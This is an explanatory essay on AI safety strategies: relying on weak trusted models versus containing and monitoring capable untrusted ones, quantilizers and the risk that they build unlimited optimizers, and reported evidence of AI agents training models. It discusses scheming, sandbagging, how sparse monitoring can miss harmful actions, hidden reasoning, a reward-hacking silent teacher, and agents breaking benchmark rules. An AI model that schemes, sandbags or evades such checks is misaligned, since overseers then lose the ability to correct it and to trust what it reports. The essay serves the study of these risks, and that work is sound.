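# Using capable AI that is not trusted, instead of relying on weak AI, for safety

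## Relying on an AI's weakness, or on monitoring and containment

A basic problem in AI safety is how to get useful work from an AI system whose aims nobody can verify. A developer may face this problem as a choice between two models. Suppose a software company has an older language model that writes short pieces of code, often gets them wrong, and seems much too weak to do serious harm. It also has a newer model that can do a week of an engineer's work. The newer model has behaved well in every test so far, but the company cannot vouch for it, because a model with harmful aims and enough skill to hide them would have passed those tests too.

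The company could stay with the older model. Safety would then depend on that model being too weak to do anything terrible, whatever its aims. Or the company could use the newer model, assume that it might be dangerous, and rely on *containment* and *monitoring*. Containment means technical limits on what a model can reach or change. Monitoring means checking a model's actions, and where possible its reasoning, so that someone can stop harm in time. For example, the company might let the newer model edit a copy of the company's code but not the live version, and have an engineer read every change before it goes live.

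This choice is difficult because a model's dangerous abilities are often the same as its useful ones, so developers can't remove the first and keep the second. For example, a model that can find and repair a security flaw in a large program has most of what it needs to exploit that flaw.

### The basic terms

Whether an AI system causes harm depends on what it can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings allow. *Capability* is what a system can do when it tries, with the tools it has. A model that could break into a web server, given a terminal and a few hours, has that capability even if nobody ever asks it to do so. *Propensity* is what a system tends to do. Two coding models may be equally able to delete a failing test so that a program appears to work, but they differ in propensity if one does this in about one in ten attempts and the other almost never does.

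An *affordance* is something in a system's environment that it can use to act, such as a tool, a credential, a network connection or a budget. A password that an engineer has left in a readable file is an affordance, even if the engineer didn't mean the model to have it. Capabilities and affordances together determine what a system can do. In *option control*, an essay on preventing AI systems from taking power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a developer can therefore limit an AI's options by restricting either one. Using a weak model restricts capabilities, while containment restricts affordances. Neither requires the developer to know the model's propensities, which are harder to establish than its capabilities or affordances.

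A system is *misaligned* if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. For instance, developers might train a model to write correct programs but get one that pursues high test scores by any available means. Such a model may not hide its aims, and its developers may soon notice the problem. The harder case is *scheming*, in which a misaligned model hides its aims and behaves well until it has a good chance of achieving them.

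An *untrusted model* is one for which the developer has not ruled out misaligned behaviour that could cause serious harm. The company's newer model is untrusted in this sense, although it may be harmless. A *trusted model* is one that the developer judges safe to rely on, usually because it is too weak to scheme effectively, as the older model seems to be. This trust means only that the developer has ruled out a deliberate and well-hidden plan. A weak model can still wipe a database by mistake, and the developer still has to guard against that.

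In *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* (2023), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, explained why the labels "trusted" and "untrusted" tend to follow a model's capability. Developers had no reliable way to determine a model's aims by inspecting it, but they could test whether it was capable of scheming and trust it if it was not. Sorting models this way leaves a developer with weak models that it trusts and strong ones that it does not. Shlegeris put the chance that scheming would become a notable problem before AI made people obsolete at less than 50 per cent, which he considered high enough to plan for. He also expected the distinction between trusted and untrusted models to stop being useful if researchers found another dependable way to rule out scheming.

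A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. For the older model in the example, the safety case might consist of test results in which the model fails to carry out a break-in, together with reasons to think that the tests drew out its full ability. For the newer model, the company would have to describe the restrictions around it and give evidence that they hold. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a robber who will not steal a diamond, either because he is an infant (an inability argument) or because he is in jail (a control argument).

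### Boxing and stunting

The idea of limiting what an AI can reach or do is older than today's language models. In the 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even an AI this limited would be difficult to control.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave a fuller catalogue of methods in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book is about AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field, and its ninth chapter covers how the builders could make sure that such an AI serves their wishes. Bostrom treats this as a new form of an old problem in economics. Someone who hires an agent to find a house cannot easily check how many houses the agent looked at or how hard they bargained, and the agent will not have to live in the house. The builders of an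 AI would be in a similar position, except that their agent might be much cleverer than they are.

Bostrom divides the possible remedies into *motivation selection*, which gives the system aims that its builders would endorse, and *capability control*, which limits what the system can do, whatever its aims. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists boxing and stunting as separate forms of capability control. It also lists incentives that make cooperation the system's best course and tripwires that shut the system down if it crosses some boundary.

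*Boxing* limits what the system can reach. Its builders might physically isolate the machine, with only a few ways to act on the outside world. They might also restrict what information flows in and out, at the extreme allowing only typed questions and yes-or-no answers. Bostrom worries that physical isolation may have weaknesses the builders overlooked, giving them a false sense of security. He also worries that the system might manipulate people, since it must have some contact with them to be useful. Each channel the builders close also limits what the system can do for them.

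*Stunting* limits what the system can do. The builders might run it on slow hardware, reduce its memory or restrict the data it learns from. Bostrom sees a dilemma here, which the philosopher John Danaher set out in a summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. If the builders stunt the system too much, it is just another piece of unintelligent software, but if they stunt it too little, it may overcome its limits. Restricting the data does not obviously help, since a very intelligent system might infer a good deal about other subjects from a narrow body of facts, such as facts about peptide chemistry.

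The older model in the company's choice is weak because it came earlier, not because anyone stunted it. The dilemma still applies, since the weakness that leads the company to trust the model also makes it not much help. Boxing also makes a system less useful, but this is easier to adjust because the system keeps its abilities and its operators can decide which channels to open for each task. A stunted system lacks the missing abilities in every task, including those where they would have been harmless.

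The tripwire is the method in Bostrom's list that is closest to monitoring. According to the summary for IEET, a tripwire might respond to an attempt to get out of the box, a suspicious change in the system's internal processing, or a test result that reveals a new ability. Bostrom thought tripwires were useful during development, in combination with other methods, but he foresaw that developers might lose patience with a safeguard that kept interrupting their work. Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book, felt that Bostrom had paid too little attention to cutting off the electricity. But that requires someone to notice in time that there is a reason to cut it off.

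*Superintelligence 13* raises a more general objection to capability control in its notes. Boxes, stunting and tripwires may help only temporarily, because a careless developer that doesn't restrain its system can overtake a careful one that does. According to the same notes, this may be too pessimistic, because a restrained system might be nearly as useful as an unrestrained one, or might at least help people reach a safer position. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much useful work a developer can get from a restrained system.

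Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, so his doubts about boxing apply less directly to systems with roughly human abilities. Carlsmith argues that pessimism about boxing a superintelligence has led people to neglect such limits in general, particularly for systems about as capable as people or somewhat more capable.

### What each strategy promises

A model that cannot carry out a serious attack is safe in any realistic setting, whatever its goals, whoever is using it and whichever passwords it can find. The company could give its older model to another department without analysing the risk again. This strong guarantee needs no upkeep once the developer has established it, but the developer gives up the work that a stronger model would have done.

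The guarantee holds only if the model's weakness is measured correctly. Testers can overestimate the weakness by giving the model worse tools than users will have after release, or by testing for the wrong abilities. The model may also fail the test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

In 2023, Shlegeris proposed a test of this kind, consisting largely of multiple-choice questions. Some would ask how an AI with hidden aims ought to proceed. Others would check how well the model understood its own situation, such as whether it knew what share of the code it writes a person reads before running it. He was fairly confident that sandbagging would not defeat the test, because developers could train the model on similar questions with known answers to bring out whatever ability it had. Based on his conversations with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, he expected it to do rather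 badly.

He also assumed that a scheming model would have to think its strategy through silently, within a single pass of computation. One reader of the essay suggested that a more advanced model might learn to spread its planning over many passes. He conceded that the argument fails if a model has somewhere to keep notes that nobody else can read. This matters more now that developers build models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model can scheme only by thinking in writing, its developer can call it safely weak only as long as someone can read and understand what it writes, so the claim of weakness partly depends on monitoring. Another reader objected that a model that learns by imitating human text could pick up deceit from the text without being clever enough to invent it.

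Even a perfect measurement of a model's capabilities applies only to that model, so developers must measure each new one. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), if capabilities keep advancing, systems will eventually cross dangerous thresholds, and developers will no longer be able to argue that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities.

Containment and monitoring offer a more limited assurance, because they provide safety only in the setting the developer has built and only while the measures hold. Suppose the company has shown that its newer model can do no serious harm while it works on a copy of the code, without internet access, as an engineer watches. That result no longer applies once someone connects the model to the live system or gives it a new credential. In exchange for these limits, the company can use the stronger model. But for as long as the model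 runs, the company must spend reviewers' time, accept delays and forgo the tasks that the restrictions rule out.

Carlsmith points out that if overseers could recognise every harmful action and block it in time, the model's motives would no longer matter for preventing a takeover. Overseers could fail either by examining a harmful action and not seeing what is wrong with it, or by not examining it until it is too late. Carlsmith gives an example in which overseers check only one action in a thousand, chosen at random. If a model needs only five harmful actions to succeed, the chance that all five go unchecked is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5 per cent. Checking more actions improves the odds but costs more. Checks also need to be fast, because one that comes after the damage can only help with the next attempt.

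The gap in ability between the overseers and the model also matters. Shlegeris thought that by the time AI could speed up an AI company's work tenfold, the untrusted models would be roughly as intelligent as people and the trusted ones somewhat less so. Under those conditions, people have a fair chance of understanding what they are reviewing. He left open the possibility that strong models would always get past checks that depend on weaker ones. Carlsmith is quite pessimistic about relying heavily on blocking a full superintelligence's routes to power when people have only fairly weak AI to help them. He thinks they would need help from more advanced systems, which would again raise the question of whether those systems can be trusted.

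The two strategies can also work together. A developer can use a trusted model, along with the limited time of people it trusts, to monitor an untrusted one. The company would keep its older model to inspect the newer model's work cheaply. Shlegeris and others developed this approach into what they call *AI control*, meaning safety measures that should hold even if the model is misaligned and works against them. The combination works only if the older model is too weak to scheme and the checks around the newer one hold.

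Developers mix these strategies, so it is not always obvious which one they are relying on in a particular case. Four questions help to clarify this. What did the developer rely on: a measured lack of ability, containment, monitoring, or a mixture? What did that guarantee, and in which settings? What were the drawbacks, including useful work the system could not do? What happened when people used the system or tested the safety claim?

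## Quantilizers: a limited optimizer that can still build an unlimited one

A developer might limit how hard an AI system searches for the best action, instead of stunting or boxing it. An *optimizer* searches over possible actions or designs for those that score highest on some objective. An unlimited optimizer always takes the top-scoring action, which is dangerous if the objective omits something that people care about. For example, an unlimited optimizer that trades shares purely for profit would crash the market if that were the most profitable action.

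Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, proposed a more limited design in a 2016 workshop paper. Her *quantilizer* picks at random from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, instead of taking the single best. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes the result as a compromise between a human and an unlimited optimizer. The online forum LessWrong's reference page, *Quantilization*, calls it more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. It is still useful here because its safety guarantee is exact, so we can see exactly where the guarantee stops.

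### How a quantilizer chooses

Suppose a software company wants a plan for reducing fraudulent payments in an online shop. It first needs a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible plan. The company might use the plans its own engineers would write, weighted by how likely they are to write each one. The system then ranks the plans by estimated utility, which here means the expected drop in fraud, and draws one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 0.01, the company could approximate this by sampling 10,000 plans from the base distribution, keeping the 100 that score highest and picking one of those at random.

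Rejecting every payment would score very well because it would prevent all payment fraud, so an unlimited optimizer would choose that plan. Engineers would almost never propose it, so it would rarely be among the 100, and the quantilizer would probably pick something more sensible, such as extra checks on new accounts.

The fraction q sets how far the system departs from the engineers. With q equal to 1, the system imitates them. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an optimizer that takes the best plan any engineer might write. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe. They also worry that as operators accept more risk, performance will seem to improve until the system fails, possibly all at once.

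### The guarantee

Let P(a) be the probability of an action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops every action below the cut-off. It multiplies the probability of every action above the cut-off by 1/q, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. An action that straddles the cut-off gets only part of this increase. So for every action,

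Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of each action, which can be any number that isn't negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of drawing an action from the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. If the engineers' plans cause an average of $1,000 in unforeseen damage, the plans of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 cause at most $100,000 on average.

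This holds for every such cost at once, so the company doesn't need to know what its objective omits. A quantilizer also gets the most utility possible under this limit. If no action's probability may rise by more than a factor of 1/q, a system does best by raising the probabilities of the top actions by the full factor and giving the rest zero probability, as a quantilizer does.

The same inequality limits the chance of any particular kind of event. If A is a set of actions, the company can set the cost at 1 for actions in A and 0 for all others. The expected cost is then just the probability of A, so

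Q(A) ≤ P(A)/q.

Ryan Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, showed that this guarantee assumes a limit on how much better an action can be than the objective suggests, although the action may be far worse. Without that limit, the engineers' plans might have an acceptable average only because enormous hidden benefits offset enormous hidden harms, and the quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. If there is no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee. In *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year, Carey added that doing moderately better than a person must be enough for the task, and that the designers must convey everything important, either in the objective or through the behaviour they demonstrate.

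Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives. A car had to reach a finish line quickly, but its objective rewarded it for being far to the right. A hopping robot had to move forward, but its objective rewarded it for leaning forward. The third task was a pinball game where a player can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. In all three, an unlimited optimizer scored well on the flawed objective but badly on the real task, where the quantilizers did better.

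The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. Pinball alone met the conditions of the guarantee, so the results correspond only loosely to the theory. The tasks also gave the system no way to build another system, so they didn't test the more serious problem, which is that a quantilizer could build an unlimited optimizer.

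### The successor problem

A limit on how a system chooses its actions does not automatically apply to the things it makes. This problem also affects the *satisficer*, an older idea for a system that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. *Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of a system whose task is to paint one car pink. If the system accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, it might build an unlimited optimizer that would almost certainly get the car painted, since that plan also reaches the threshold.

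In *Reflective stability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky names the property that the satisficer lacks. A system is reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can modify itself or build a successor, it only builds successors that think similarly in that respect. A satisficer may approve another satisficer as its successor, but nothing stops it from approving an unlimited optimizer. Even without replacing itself, a satisficer might create parts that don't satisfice, either inside itself or in its surroundings, as Arbital's *Other-izing* points out.

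MIRI suggested that a quantilizer might avoid this problem. Building an unlimited optimizer can be an excellent way to reach a threshold, but a quantilizer has no threshold to reach. It draws its plans from the base distribution, so it will rarely hand a task to an unlimited optimizer if doing so is very unlikely under that distribution. *Mild optimization* presents this as the most important idea in Taylor's proposal. Demski and Garrabrant were less hopeful, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. These views are compatible, since the method contains no rule about successors and any protection has to come from the base distribution.

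Another worry is that a clever enough system with an ordinary utility function would remove its own randomness, because it gains nothing by sometimes choosing a worse outcome. *Infrafunctions and robust optimization*, a mathematical post on LessWrong, proposes a system that judges each way of choosing an action by its worst result across a set of utility functions. Any single action might be terrible according to one of these functions, so the system does best by choosing randomly among many actions and has no incentive to stop.

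One commenter on the post accepted the approach but thought its assumptions hid most of the difficulty. The approach requires the stated and true objectives to differ little, on average, across the base distribution. Simple base distributions don't clearly separate plans that create optimizers from other plans, so the commenter expected most of the highest-scoring plans to create one. Even a quantilizer that kept to its own method perfectly would then tend to build an optimizer that doesn't use that method.

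### Two worked examples

The base distribution's protection depends on how often it produces plans that build a dangerous optimizer. Let A be the set of these plans, and let q be 0.01 throughout.

Suppose first that the company uses a quantilizer to schedule deliveries, and that one base plan in a million builds a dangerous optimizer. The chance that the quantilizer draws such a plan is then at most 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. That is a real assurance, but the risk adds up with use. If the company draws 1,000 plans in a year, the chance that at least one builds a dangerous optimizer could be as high as 1 in 10.

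Now suppose the company uses the quantilizer for technical work, such as the fraud problem. An obvious way to catch fraud is to train a model on past payments. Suppose the base distribution imitates engineers who train a model in 5% of their plans. If the company can't tell in advance which of these models would be dangerous, it has to count all of them as dangerous. The bound on the probability of a dangerous plan is then 0.05/0.01 = 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

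The quantilizer could train a model every time. Plans that do so make up 5 per cent of the base distribution, and the quantilizer chooses only from the top 1 per cent. If training a model is the best way to reduce fraud, these plans could make up that entire 1 per cent. The bound is useless once P(A) is at least q.

Raising q helps only a little. At q = 0.5 the bound falls to 1 in 10, but the system then picks at random from the better half of the engineers' plans, which is not much better than asking an engineer. No value of q can bring the bound below 1 in 20, because the engineers themselves train models that often.

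Most models may well be harmless. A program that flags suspicious payments, for example, is very unlikely to take over the company. If only one in 50,000 of the training plans would produce a dangerous optimizer, then the dangerous plans are again one in a million of all plans, and the bound is again 1 in 10,000. But establishing that figure requires judging the danger of systems that don't exist yet. The engineers' past record may not be enough to establish it either, because a plan to train the largest model that the budget allows, and then let it manage payments, becomes more dangerous as computing power gets cheaper, even if the plan's wording never changes.

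So the guarantee requires optimizer-building to be rare in the base distribution, but it tends to be common in distributions that are useful for technical work. Engineers train models because it solves their problems, and some AI agents now train them too. The company could imitate people who never train models, such as bookkeepers, but few of their plans would help much with its software.

### Repeated choices and imperfect imitation

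Both examples treat a plan as a single choice. If the system quantilizes each step separately, the factor of 1/q applies at every step. With q = 0.01, the combined factor is 10,000 after two steps and a million after three. A three-step sequence that engineers would follow one time in a million could happen every time. MIRI listed repeated games among the cases that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

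Vanessa Kosoy extended the method to repeated decisions in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018), assuming that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. That assumption doesn't suit building an optimizer, because collecting data, renting computers and writing a training script may each be harmless even though doing all of them is dangerous. The company could avoid the problem by sampling one complete plan at the start, but the system would then have to rank plans that cover everything that might happen along the way.

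The company also has no exact record of how likely its engineers are to write each plan, so it would probably train a model to imitate them and use that as the base distribution. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a serious weakness in this approach by studying a related method that developers use on language models. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further with rewards while penalising it for moving too far from the original model. The penalty uses *KL divergence*, a measure, in nats, of how easily an observer could tell the new behaviour from the old.

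*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the policy that this training would ideally produce. The policy multiplies each action's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Unlike a quantilizer, it has no cut-off and no fixed cap of 1/q on how much more likely an action can become, but it depends on the base distribution in the same way. If engineers would train a model one time in twenty, a system that always trains one need only diverge from the base distribution by ln 20, or about 3 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can diverge by up to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

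Cohen and his co-authors showed that a good imitator cannot always rule out an action, even if the demonstrators would never take it. In an unfamiliar situation the imitator has too little evidence to do so, and it should be especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour. Further training for reward can then make that behaviour common. They proved this for an idealised predictor that no real computer could run. More training data hardly helps in their model, because simple events without precedent keep occurring.

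Cohen and colleagues also ran a small experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model, as the base model. The system played a teacher in a chat and got a higher reward when the simulated student's replies sounded more positive. When it was allowed to depart from the base model by 20 nats over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the system moved some way towards silence. A departure of 10 nats is enough to turn something the base model would do about once in 22,000 conversations into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubted that real teachers met such students with repeated silence even that often. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the base model's above the 10-nat system's about 85 per cent of the time. The experiment was too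 small to confirm the whole theory, but it did show the system exploiting behaviour that the base model's imitation of people had failed to exclude.

This makes a quantilizer less secure than it looks, even in the delivery example. Suppose one in a million of the engineers' plans would build a dangerous optimizer, but their imitator assigns such plans a probability of one in a thousand for an unusual request. The bound on the quantilizer's chance of choosing such a plan for that request then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

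### Four remedies and what they assume

Forbidding the system to build optimizers would work only if someone could define an optimizer and recognise one inside a plan. A short script that tries a thousand prices and keeps the most profitable is an optimizer in the ordinary sense. *Mild optimization* notes that at many points in a system's reasoning, taking the top-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random good one, so more optimization can easily creep in. A narrow ban would miss cases like these, and a broad one would forbid model training and much ordinary software.

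*Mild optimization* would allow some successors if they are also mild, but then somebody has to check that they are. It makes an exception for a system that runs only on fixed, known algorithms and builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. Such a system might well be safe, but it would not be very useful to a software company.

The developer could also remove the dangerous plans from the base distribution before the system ranks anything. If the filter were perfect, the quantilizer would never choose such a plan, because zero multiplied by 1/q is still zero. A filter that misses some plans has to be extremely accurate. Suppose again that one plan in twenty trains a model, and that the filter misses one in a hundred of these. About one in 2,000 of the remaining plans still trains a model, and the bound is about 5 per cent. To bring the bound back to 1 in 10,000, the filter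 could miss no more than about one in 50,000. The plans it misses may also be among those that score best, in which case the probability of choosing one would be close to the bound. The filter would also have to tell harmless models from dangerous ones and let the harmless ones through, or the company couldn't go on using the quantilizer for fraud detection.

If the base distribution is a learned imitation, deleting examples from its training data isn't enough, because the imitator may still give some probability to actions it has never seen. Cohen and his co-authors propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still plausible model of the demonstrators. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. With high probability, the imitator never makes an action more likely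 than the real demonstrators would, so a system held close to it won't do things the demonstrators never attempt.

Nobody yet knows how to run this imitator efficiently, and people have to be available when it asks for help. More importantly for the successor problem, the promise covers only what the demonstrators never do, so it doesn't rule out building an optimizer if the demonstrators are engineers who train models. The developer would have to find demonstrators who never build optimizers but can still show the system how to do the company's work.

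Keeping the system too weak to build a dangerous optimizer would make the bound unnecessary. The system might sample a plan to build one but fail to carry it out. This requires that developers measure the weakness correctly and that no affordance, such as access to a stronger model, makes up for it. It also assumes that the system can be good at software and bad at training powerful models, although the two need many of the same skills. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) asks whether alignment has to be reflectively stable before people can safely delegate useful intellectual work to AI. The answer affects how much usefulness the developer gives up by keeping the system weak. The loss is small if systems can do enough of that work before they can build dangerous successors, but otherwise the developer loses most of what the system was for.

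The remaining option, in keeping with AI control, is to accept that the system can build an optimizer, and to contain both the system and whatever it builds. The company might limit the computing power available for training, keep new models away from live payments, and have an engineer review each model before anyone uses it. Containment lowers the cost c(a) of a bad plan, even if the plan remains just as likely. If it cuts the expected harm from the base plans by a factor of 1,000, the guaranteed limit on the quantilizer's expected harm falls by the same factor.

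This remedy lets the company keep using the system for technical work, but it assumes that the containment holds against the successor. The successor may be more capable than the system the company designed the restrictions for. It also doesn't have to limit itself to actions an engineer would take, so the quantilizer's guarantee doesn't help the company predict the successor's behavior.

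## AI agents that build AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI

A quantilizer's guarantee fails if the engineers it imitates often train models. This would matter less if a system could do useful technical work while being too weak to build a dangerous optimizer. In 2022, when AI agents could do very little research, people working on AI safety were already arguing about how useful a weak system could be. Anthropic and OpenAI now use agents for much of their research, so there is some evidence about what useful systems can build.

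### The dispute over weak but useful AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the pessimistic answer in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He argued that it isn't enough for one careful developer to build a safe AGI, because other developers will soon be able to build their own, and one of them may make a fatal mistake. He thinks someone has to prevent that, and he calls an action that would do so a *pivotal act*.

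Yudkowsky argued that an AGI too weak to be dangerous could not carry out a pivotal act, which would have to stop every other AI developer. The act would need to be too hard for people to carry out today without AI, yet easy enough for a system that couldn't do serious harm. He saw no reason why such an act should exist, and he pointed out that nobody had named one. His stand-in for a pivotal act is destroying all the world's graphics chips, which developers use to train AI, and a system that could do this would already be dangerous.

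Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that such systems could arrive soon. But he thought the search for a single pivotal act was misguided, and that AI could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research and giving people convincing evidence of the risk. He expected AI systems to propose ideas and find problems in those ideas well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could double it, he thought, they could also greatly speed up alignment research, though he conceded that this would not make the problem go away.

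Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly about what counts as useful. Christiano would call a system useful if it found mistakes in safety research twice as fast as a person does, because better safety research makes later systems less dangerous. Such a system achieves little by Yudkowsky's standard, because a careless developer can still build a dangerous AGI the following year. Yudkowsky also doubts that people could check an AI's contributions to alignment research, while Christiano thinks checking research is usually much easier than producing it.

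Both arguments allow for useful systems that can train models. Christiano's depends on there being a period when systems can help with research but can't yet overpower people. Much alignment research consists of training models and studying how they behave, so a system that is good at this research can probably train models. If so, even knowing that a system is useful only in Christiano's more modest sense gives little reason to think it can't build an optimizer.

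### What "building an optimizer" can mean

The phrase "build an optimizer" covers at least three abilities, and a system may have one without the others:

- **Training a model with existing tools.** An agent downloads a model that someone else has made, collects data and trains the model to do a task better. The training run is itself an optimizer, since it searches over the model's internal settings for those that score best. The trained model may be harmless and much weaker than the agent.
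- **Improving on the state of the art.** An agent finds a better method or produces a better system than human experts have managed.
- **Producing a stronger successor without people.** An agent decides what to build, does the research, trains a system more capable than itself and puts it to use.

A software company that wants a fraud detector doesn't need a new training method, so an agent that only trains models with existing tools could be enough. But a company that develops the most advanced AI wants to improve on the state of the art, which gives it a reason to look for agents that can do so.

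### Training a model with existing tools

Once developers have trained a *base model* to predict text, they use *post-training* to teach it to follow instructions and answer questions well. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do post-training on their own. Each agent got a small base model, a test on which to raise that model's score, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful chip for AI work. It got no starter code, training data or human help. The researchers used four base models and seven tests, which covered mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and *function calling*, the skill of using software tools correctly.

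In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the base model Gemma-3-4B at writing short programs. It began training on about 200,000 examples, but the training was too slow and timed out. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished training and found that the evaluation failed because a file was missing. It downloaded the file, then used the remaining time to train on more data. Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37.3 per cent. The run took a little over nine hours and cost $4.62 in Claude usage fees, not counting the chip.

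The best agent in the study used Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the base models. The developers' own post-trained versions of those models averaged 51.1 per cent. Some of the agent's gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the expected format, since the base models reached 18.1 per cent without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples. A later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9 per cent for the best agent.

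Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results on three of the four base models. With one of them, Qwen3-4B, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5 per cent. The base model scored 4.5 per cent and the developer's version 44.8 per cent, so the agent closed almost four-fifths of the gap. The best agent in the original study closed a little over a third, but that figure is an average over four base models, so the two are not strictly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol was still far behind the developer's version in creative writing, scoring 13.6 per cent against 49.2.

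Some researchers now train agents specifically for this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates post-training tasks for agents to practise on. Others have improved agents' scores by structuring their work, for example into separate steps for planning, preparing data and checking results.

There is good evidence, from outside the companies that make the agents, that agents can train models with existing tools, and anyone with a rented chip can repeat the test. But the base models have at most about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are much less capable than the agents that train them, so the benchmark does not show that an agent can make a model as capable as itself. Rank and colleagues also found that agents sometimes broke the rules to get better scores, and they called for careful containment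 as agents become more capable.

### Improving on human experts

Agents have beaten human experts at some narrow tasks. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67 per cent. Google had far more computing power and a team of specialists, but it was training the model to do many things, while the agent only had to raise its score on one test. Rank and colleagues took this as evidence that agents can improve a fixed score, but not that they can match a team's general post-training work.

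Anthropic has reported a larger advantage on another narrow task. It gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

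The possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have already worked hard on the code that trains Anthropic's largest models, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train those models 52 times as fast. The comparison with a person is more informative because the model and the person had the same task. It shows that the model is better than a skilled researcher at one part of research, where someone else has chosen the goal and a computer can measure success.

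Anthropic also tried its agents on an open problem in alignment, which makes the result especially relevant to Christiano's argument. The problem was how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment.

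But the method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The experiment supports Christiano's view that AI can contribute to safety research before it can do everything, but only for a problem where progress is easy to score. It does less to answer Yudkowsky's doubt about checking, which is most serious when nobody knows how to tell a real solution from one that only looks good.

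### How much of the companies' research agents do

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of how far they have automated their own work. The measures are defined differently, and some are easy to misread.

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that went into production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. It may be slightly too low, since some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools and Anthropic's records have gaps. People still chose what to build and reviewed the results, so the figure does not measure Claude's share of the engineering.

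It also doesn't mean that the engineers are five times as productive. A 2025 post from Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code that has very little value. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

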